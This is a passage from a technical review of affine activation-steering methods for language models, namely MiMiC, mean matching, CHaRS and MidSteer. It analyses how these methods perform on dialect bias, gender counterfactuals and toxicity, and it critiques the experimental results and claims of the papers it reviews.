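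A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that AAE shifts a tweet's representation by a fixed vector $d$ and positive sentiment shifts it by a fixed vector $v$. If a share $p$ of the AAE tweets and $1-p$ of the SAE tweets are positive, the difference between the dialect means is

$$\mu_{\text{AAE}}-\mu_{\text{SAE}}=d+(2p-1)\,v.$$

At $p=0.95$ the shift is $d+0.9v$, so mean matching adds nearly the whole sentiment vector to every SAE tweet. This moves the mostly negative SAE tweets very close to the mostly positive AAE tweets. The difference between the average positive and the average negative tweet shrinks to $4p(1-p)\,v$, which is $0.84v$ at $p=0.7$, $0.36v$ at $p=0.9$ and $0.19v$ at $p=0.95$. Accuracy in the experiment also falls as $p$ rises. In this model, fitting the map on a balanced subset would make the shift exactly $d$ and leave sentiment intact, so it is a good idea to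 balance the data before fitting if enough labels are available.

The loss of accuracy also makes the small gaps less impressive, because a classifier whose predictions don't depend on its input has no gap. Matching the covariances did not help in this experiment either. Mean matching left a smaller gap than MiMiC in seven of the ten subsets and was at least as accurate in all ten.

### Toxicity in generated text

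Singh and colleagues used GPT-2 large for the toxicity experiment. They fitted both maps on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic online comments, and represented each comment by the last-layer vector at its last token. During generation, they applied the map at every step where the current vector was at least as close to the toxic mean as to the non-toxic mean. This test is a linear classifier. Its boundary lies halfway between the two means, perpendicular to the line joining them, and does not depend on the covariances that MiMiC uses.

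The maps are fitted on vectors that each represent a complete comment, but during generation they are applied to vectors that represent unfinished sentences. These may have different class means and covariances. If they do, the steered vectors will not have the statistics of non-toxic unfinished sentences, and the maps will no longer be optimal for the task.

The edit happens in the last layer, so it affects the text only through the choice of the next token. The model multiplies the last-layer vector by a fixed matrix $U$ to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. When the gate opens, mean matching adds the same vector $U\delta$ to the scores, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. This changes the odds between any two tokens by a factor that doesn't depend on the context. MiMiC also multiplies the representation by $W$,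 so its effect on the odds does depend on the context.

Singh and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each continuation by how likely a person would be to consider it toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than the rate of toxic continuations. If every continuation were equally and independently likely to be toxic, a toxicity probability of 0.25 would correspond to about 1.1% of continuations being toxic, and 0.09 to about 0.4%.

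They measured the fluency of the generated text by its perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. They also measured how well the steered model itself predicted WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check whether steering worsened its predictions on harmless text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of generated text | WikiText-2 perplexity |
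|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching, gated | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC, gated | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching, no gate | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, no gate | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.3 | – |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.2 | – |

With the gate, MiMiC reduced toxicity more than mean matching did, but it made the text less fluent and slightly more repetitive. The ratio of distinct words to total tokens fell from 0.58 to 0.54 with MiMiC and did not change with mean matching.

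DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text. DExperts fine-tunes one copy of the model on toxic text and another on non-toxic text, runs both alongside the original, and adds the difference between their outputs to the original's output. This takes about 3.3 times as long per token as running GPT-2 alone. Gated MiMiC needs labelled comments but no fine-tuning. It equals DAPT on toxicity probability and comes close on the other two measures, but DExperts does better than gated MiMiC on all three. Singh and colleagues took the figures for the competing methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences from MiMiC don't mean much.

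### What removing the gate costs

Without the gate, MiMiC reached the lowest expected maximum toxicity in the comparison, 0.17, but WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 22.6 to 54.0. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next word fell from about 1 in 23 to 1 in 54. Such a rise is expected because the ungated map also moves and distorts vectors already in the non-toxic class. Singh and colleagues left ungated MiMiC out of their main results because of the higher perplexity, since the method is supposed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

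Mean matching did far less damage without its gate, raising WikiText-2 perplexity only from 22.7 to 23.7. Its toxicity was then close to gated MiMiC's, with slightly lower expected maximum toxicity and slightly higher toxicity probability. Its WikiText-2 perplexity was also a little lower, but its generated text was somewhat less fluent. For toxicity in GPT-2, adding one fixed vector at every step was therefore about as good as estimating two covariance matrices and using a gate. The experiment did not try adding a larger multiple of the mean difference, which Subramani and colleagues had needed to change a sentence's sentiment. Part of MiMiC's advantage over gated mean matching may therefore come from making a stronger edit rather than from matching covariances.

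The preprint contains a nonlinear variant of gated MiMiC that is absent from the thesis's results. At each step, the algorithm writes the current vector as a weighted average of 40 randomly chosen vectors. It applies MiMiC only to the chosen vectors that lie closer to the toxic mean, recombines all 40 with the same weights, and repeats the process three times. This lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.22 and toxicity probability to 0.04, with only 8% more computing time per token than GPT-2 alone. WikiText-2 perplexity rose to 31.4, between the figures for MiMiC with and without its gate. The variant has none of the theoretical guarantees of the affine maps.

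*GAPS* (2026) also found that gates protect fluency. It tested two methods that decide at each token whether to steer, on Gemma-3 (4B) and Qwen-3 (1.7B). Both methods had lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. This is compatible with *Breaking Bad Tokens*, where constant steering was more reliable, because a gate can miss some toxic text and still leave harmless text unsteered.

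### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of MiMiC itself on bias or toxicity in a model newer than Llama 2. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) included mean matching and MiMiC in a toxicity comparison, but again used GPT-2 large. It also tested truthfulness on Llama 3 8B, without MiMiC. Abdullaev and colleagues measured toxicity on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but their baseline was Linear-AcT, a different method that learns an affine map from source to target representations.

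Other researchers have reused the MiMiC formula for different purposes. *SAKE* (2025) applies it to knowledge editing, which changes what a model outputs about a particular fact. When a prompt concerns an edited fact, SAKE replaces the representation of the prompt's last token with the map's output. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses the same map to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in an image. It first projects the representations onto a smaller subspace, then blends each estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, because a limited sample can make the estimates too noisy to use directly.

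## Where matching two moments falls short

MiMiC gives one population of vectors the mean and covariance of another. People who use it often also assume that a steered vector shows what the same text would have looked like with the other concept value, that each class forms a single cluster, that there is enough data to estimate a full covariance matrix, and that the whole class distribution is the right thing to match. Later work tests or relaxes each of these assumptions.

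### Steered vectors as counterfactuals

The name "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals" suggests that steering the vector of a man's biography produces the vector the biography would have if its subject were a woman. *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) examined this by turning steered vectors back into text. The Bios biographies were (first) encoded with GTR-base, a model that represents a whole text as one vector, and the vectors were edited. A second model then reconstructed a text from each edited vector by generating a draft, encoding it, and using the difference between the two vectors to improve the draft.

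Annotators read 86% of the male biographies as female after MiMiC, compared with 10% of the originals. They read 82% of the female biographies as male, compared with 3% before. After LEACE, they read 66% of the originally female biographies as male, 26% as female and 8% as unclear. The reconstruction model has to choose pronouns even for a vector between the two classes, which probably explains why so few texts came out neutral.

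Other words changed along with the pronouns. Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the steered biographies with those in biographies they had encoded and reconstructed without steering. Steering from male to female made "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common, and it often changed a doctor's title from "Dr." to "Ms". Steering from female to male made "developer" and "managers" more common and "classrooms" less common. Some of these differences may still come from the reconstruction model, which changes numbers and places even without steering.

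The paper also tests a stronger variant, MiMiC+, which applies MiMiC and then adds twice the mean difference to the vector. The formula in the paper gives the difference the wrong sign, but the description and results make the intended direction clear. MiMiC+ overused stereotypes and often restructured the sentence. For example, it turned the biography of a male lawyer with a general practice into that of a woman working in family law, "spousal care" and child custody.

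The rewritten biographies can still be useful as training data. Adding MiMiC's versions to the originals reduced a profession classifier's RMS TPR gap from 14.3 to 12.1 percentage points, and adding MiMiC+'s reduced it to 10.6. Accuracy fell by less than one point in both cases. Deleting gendered words from the originals gave a gap of 11.2 points, so only MiMiC+ outperformed this much simpler method.

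A map between populations doesn't necessarily give an individual's counterfactual, for two reasons. The first is that the populations don't determine which source vector corresponds to which target vector. In the earlier two-dimensional example, MiMiC and the rotation both match the target's mean and covariance, but they pair the points differently. MiMiC's pairing moves the points least on average, but changing a person's gender in the real world might not move their biography's vector in the same way.

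The other reason is that the populations differ in more than the concept. Men and women have different mixes of professions, and this contributes to the difference between their mean representations, just as skewed data can mix sentiment into the difference between dialects. The map therefore moves a male developer's biography partly toward the professions that are more common among women, which fits the changes in vocabulary. Balancing professions before fitting the map would remove this effect, but not the effect of differences within a profession, such as a professor's field.

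### Side effects on unrelated text

For a model that writes text, a counterfactual also has to account for chance. If a steered model writes a different sentence from the original model, the cause may be the steering or just another random draw. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the two by holding the randomness fixed. Sampling a token from a language model is equivalent to adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and choosing the highest total:

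$$w_t=\arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w)+U_t(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the score of token $w$ at step $t$ and $U_t(w)$ is its noise. Given a text that the original model wrote, their algorithm samples noise values that would have led the model to write exactly that text. It then runs the steered model with the same noise. Without an edit, the text would come out unchanged.

The result depends on the sampling mechanism, because other mechanisms can give the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. The Gumbel version has the advantage that a token changes only if the edit raises the new token's probability by a larger factor than the old one's.

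Ravfogel and colleagues fitted MiMiC on 15,000 pairs of male and female professors' biographies, at layer 16 of GPT2-XL and of Llama 3 8B. They steered every token from male to female, and they do not mention a gate. Their prompts were the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences, most of which have nothing to do with gender, and they let the models generate up to 25 more tokens.

The continuations still changed. In one Llama 3 example, a moth from Sri Lanka became one from New Guinea, and in another, a song was attributed to a different album. MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts, had the smallest side effects of the techniques compared, changing about 10–15% of the text by edit distance. But edit distance can make a small change in the model look large, because one different token alters the context for all later ones. The comparison also lacks a random edit of the same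 size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to MiMiC.

The paper's appendix suggests that the edit can also miss its target. It shows how GPT2-XL continued five randomly chosen biographies with and without steering toward the female class. None of the steered continuations refers to the subject as a woman. Four use male pronouns, including one whose unsteered version used "she", and the fifth has no pronoun. Five examples can't establish a success rate, but they contrast sharply with the 86% that Avitan and colleagues found. An important difference is that Avitan and colleagues edited a single vector that had to encode the entire text, while a generating model can still take the subject's gender from the name in the prompt.

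These results are consistent with Singh and colleagues' theorems, which are about minimising the average movement of source-class vectors. Steering unrelated text without a gate applies the map to vectors outside that class, and even a small movement can change which token the model outputs.

### Classes with several clusters

A mean and a covariance describe a single cluster well, but a class may contain several. Insults and threats are both toxic text, for example, but their representations may need to move in different directions. Suppose a source class has three equally common clusters centred at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and the target clusters are centred at (0, 2), (10, −4) and (20, 2). Every cluster is round, with variance 1 in each direction. The two classes have the same mean, so mean matching does nothing. The target's vertical variance is 9 and the source's is 1, so MiMiC triples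 each point's vertical distance from the mean. This stretches each cluster into a tall ellipse but leaves the three centres where they were.

Abdullaev and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several Gaussian clouds. Their method, CHaRS, first divides each class into $K$ clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and finds the cluster centres $a_i$ (source) and $b_j$ (target). It then solves a small optimal transport problem between the clusters. The solution $P_{ij}$ says how much of source cluster $i$ to match with target cluster $j$. A regularisation term lets a cluster divide its match among several others. The map is

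$$T(h)=h+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\frac{P_{ij}\,k(h,a_i)}{\sum_{m,n}P_{mn}\,k(h,a_m)}\,(b_j-a_i),\qquad k(h,a)=e^{-\lVert h-a\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Each representation moves by a weighted average of the shifts between matched clusters, and nearby source clusters count most. With one cluster per class and $\alpha=1$, this is mean matching.

The width $\sigma$ determines how local the steering is. If $\sigma$ is small, CHaRS solves the three-cluster example, moving the outer clusters up by 2 and the middle one down by 4. Abdullaev and colleagues set $\sigma$ from the median squared distance between $h$ and the cluster centres. In the usual form of that rule, $\sigma^2$ equals the median, and blending cancels most of the shift. The centre of the left cluster then moves down by 0.1 instead of up by 2, and the centre of the middle cluster moves down by 0.7 instead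 of 4. Blending may do less harm with many clusters, but CHaRS is smoother than the phrase "cluster-by-cluster steering" suggests.

For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They steered the layers in order, fitting each layer's map after steering the earlier ones. They measured the share of toxic continuations in two ways, once with a classifier and once with a language model as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

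| Model | Method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No edit | 2.9% | 10.8% | 14.4 | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.7% | 4.6% | 14.6 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.1 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 4.8% | 14.6% | 9.2 | 65.5% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.9% | 7.7% | 9.3 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.2% | 4.8% | 9.9 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No edit | 3.4% | 10.3% | 10.1 | 74.3% |
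| | Linear-AcT | 1.8% | 6.1% | 10.4 | 73.7% |
| | CHaRS | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.6 | 73.4% |

CHaRS produced less toxic text than Linear-AcT on every model, although on Gemma the difference is within the reported variation between runs. It also had slightly higher perplexity and slightly lower MMLU scores, so the paper's claim that it does not degrade general performance is a little too strong. The toxicity comparison does not include CHaRS with a single cluster, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using several clusters.

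### Estimating a full covariance

In the full theory behind CHaRS, every pair of clusters would have its own MiMiC map. Abdullaev and colleagues replace these maps with plain shifts, because covariance estimates from limited samples are noisy and using them takes a lot of computation. At $D=4{,}096$, the width of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each covariance has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while a mean has 4,096.

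The matrix $W$ is harder to estimate than to apply. Applying it takes about 17 million multiplications per token, which is little for a model with seven billion parameters. To see the difficulty of estimating it, suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix, so the variance is 1 in every direction. With 15,000 texts, as in the Llama 3 experiment on gender, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the sample's principal axes will range from about 0.23 to 2.3. Getting all of them within 10% of the true value would take about 1.7 million texts. MiMiC would stretch or shrink the source class to remove these errors, just as it would for real differences in shape. Some of the side effects on unrelated text may therefore come from sampling noise in $W$.

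Activation Transport, a 2024 family of methods that includes Linear-AcT, avoids the problem by fitting a separate map to each coordinate. If the maps are affine, this takes only 8,192 numbers at this width, but it doesn't account for how coordinates vary together. For example, two classes might have equal means and a variance of 1 in each of two coordinates, but a correlation of 0.8 in the source class and −0.8 in the target class. A coordinate-wise map would change nothing, because each coordinate looks the same in both classes. MiMiC would shrink the source cloud to a third of its width along one diagonal and triple it along the other. A coordinate-wise map also depends on the choice of axes, since rotating both classes by 45 degrees would turn this difference in correlation into a difference in variance, which the map can correct.

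CHaRS is more limited within each cluster, because a shift can't change the cluster's variances or correlations, but it can move different clusters in different directions. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried a version that gives each cluster its own variances but no correlations. On a different task, this did not improve on plain shifts, and they suggest there may have been too little data to estimate the variances.

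Full matrices are still practical in some settings, such as SAKE's knowledge editing. Reducing the dimension first, as in the work on vision-language models, makes the covariances easier to estimate, but the map can then correct differences only in the directions that were kept.

### Matching only the link to the concept

Gaintseva and colleagues question whether steering needs to match the whole class distribution at all. Their method, MidSteer, constrains only the covariance between the representation and the concept label. It also allows for texts that have neither the source concept nor the target concept. Let $Z_1$ be 1 for texts with the source concept and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_2$ do the same for the target concept. MidSteer solves

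$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert WH+b-H\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(WH+b,\,Z_1)=\mathrm{Cov}(H,\,Z_2).$$

The average runs over all texts, and the map applies to all of them without a gate. With $c_1=\mathrm{Cov}(H,Z_1)$, $c_2=\mathrm{Cov}(H,Z_2)$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the overall mean and covariance, the solution for one pair of concepts and an invertible $\Sigma$ reduces to

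$$h\ \mapsto\ h+\beta\,(c_2-c_1)\,\frac{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}c_1},$$

where $\beta=1$ gives the optimal map and larger values make the edit stronger. Setting $c_2=0$ gives LEACE.

MidSteer's constraint is closely related to mean matching. The covariance with a 0-or-1 label equals the share of texts with the concept times the difference between those texts' mean and the overall mean. MidSteer therefore moves the source concept's mean exactly to the target concept's mean if the two concepts are equally common. Otherwise, the source mean lands elsewhere on the line through the overall mean and the target mean. Like mean matching, MidSteer is not designed to match the spread around the mean.

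MidSteer also needs less labelled data than MiMiC, because its only large matrix, $\Sigma$, does not depend on the concept and can be estimated once per model from unlabelled text. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated it from 50,000 prompts, although in a test on Llama 2 7B, using more than about 5,000 made little difference. They then needed 1,000 prompts for each concept. Because the same map applies to every input, they could build it into the model's existing weights, which adds no computation when the model runs.

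Whether MidSteer can replace a gate depends on what other texts there are. If every text has one concept or the other, as in Singh and colleagues' problem, then $c_2=-c_1$, and MidSteer becomes what Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch, which swaps the two concepts and so would make non-toxic text toxic. The problem shrinks when there are many other concepts. In an idealised case with $K$ equally common, very tight clusters whose centres are in general position, MidSteer moves the source cluster onto the target and moves the target $1/(K-1)$ of the way toward the source. The target therefore moves the whole way when there are two clusters, but only 1% of the way when there are 101.

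A test that turned horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL fits this account. MidSteer and LEACE-Switch were about equally successful at producing motorcycles from prompts for horses. But LEACE-Switch also produced horses from prompts for motorcycles. On those prompts, the images' CLIP score for "motorcycle", which measures how well they match the word, fell from 70.7 to 53.3 with LEACE-Switch and stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. MidSteer did change the images slightly, but far less than LEACE-Switch did.

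Switching concepts in text required a stronger edit. At $\beta=1$, Llama 2 still wrote about horses when asked to, and the switch worked well only at $\beta=2$ or higher. But very strong edits also affected related concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues changed chihuahuas to muffins at $\beta=5$, the relevance of answers about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7 out of 10, and muffins began to appear in them. With LEACE-Switch at the same setting, the score was 9.2.

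The toxicity experiment steered from toxicity to helpfulness and measured the average score of a toxicity classifier on prompts that were already toxic. The reflection baseline reverses a vector's component along the mean difference without whitening.

| Strength $\beta$ | Llama 2 7B: reflection | Llama 2 7B: LEACE-Switch | Llama 2 7B: MidSteer | Qwen2.5 14B: reflection | Qwen2.5 14B: LEACE-Switch | Qwen2.5 14B: MidSteer |
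|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.388 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.309 | 0.253 | 0.246 | 0.279 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.246 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.380 | 0.346 | 0.281 | 0.239 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

On Llama 2, MidSteer at best lowered toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 without changing the measured helpfulness of the answers. But this took five times the optimal strength, and at the optimal strength toxicity rose slightly. A full switch is $\beta=1$ for MidSteer but $\beta=2$ for the other two methods, so each row compares a stronger MidSteer edit with weaker alternatives. On Qwen, MidSteer had no advantage, and the reflection reached the lowest toxicity, although at that strength it made answers much less helpful. The scores have no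 error bars and move up and down as the strength increases, so small differences mean little.

MidSteer's main experiments don't include MiMiC or plain mean matching, so we can't tell from them whether constraining less works better than matching two moments. Singh and colleagues had already defined an affine steering problem and derived optimal maps for it in 2024, as the MidSteer paper's review of related work describes. Gaintseva and colleagues' description of their work as, to their knowledge, the first theoretical treatment of steering beyond erasure is therefore too broad. Their new contribution is an optimal map for replacing one concept with another when many texts have neither and the same edit is applied to every input.
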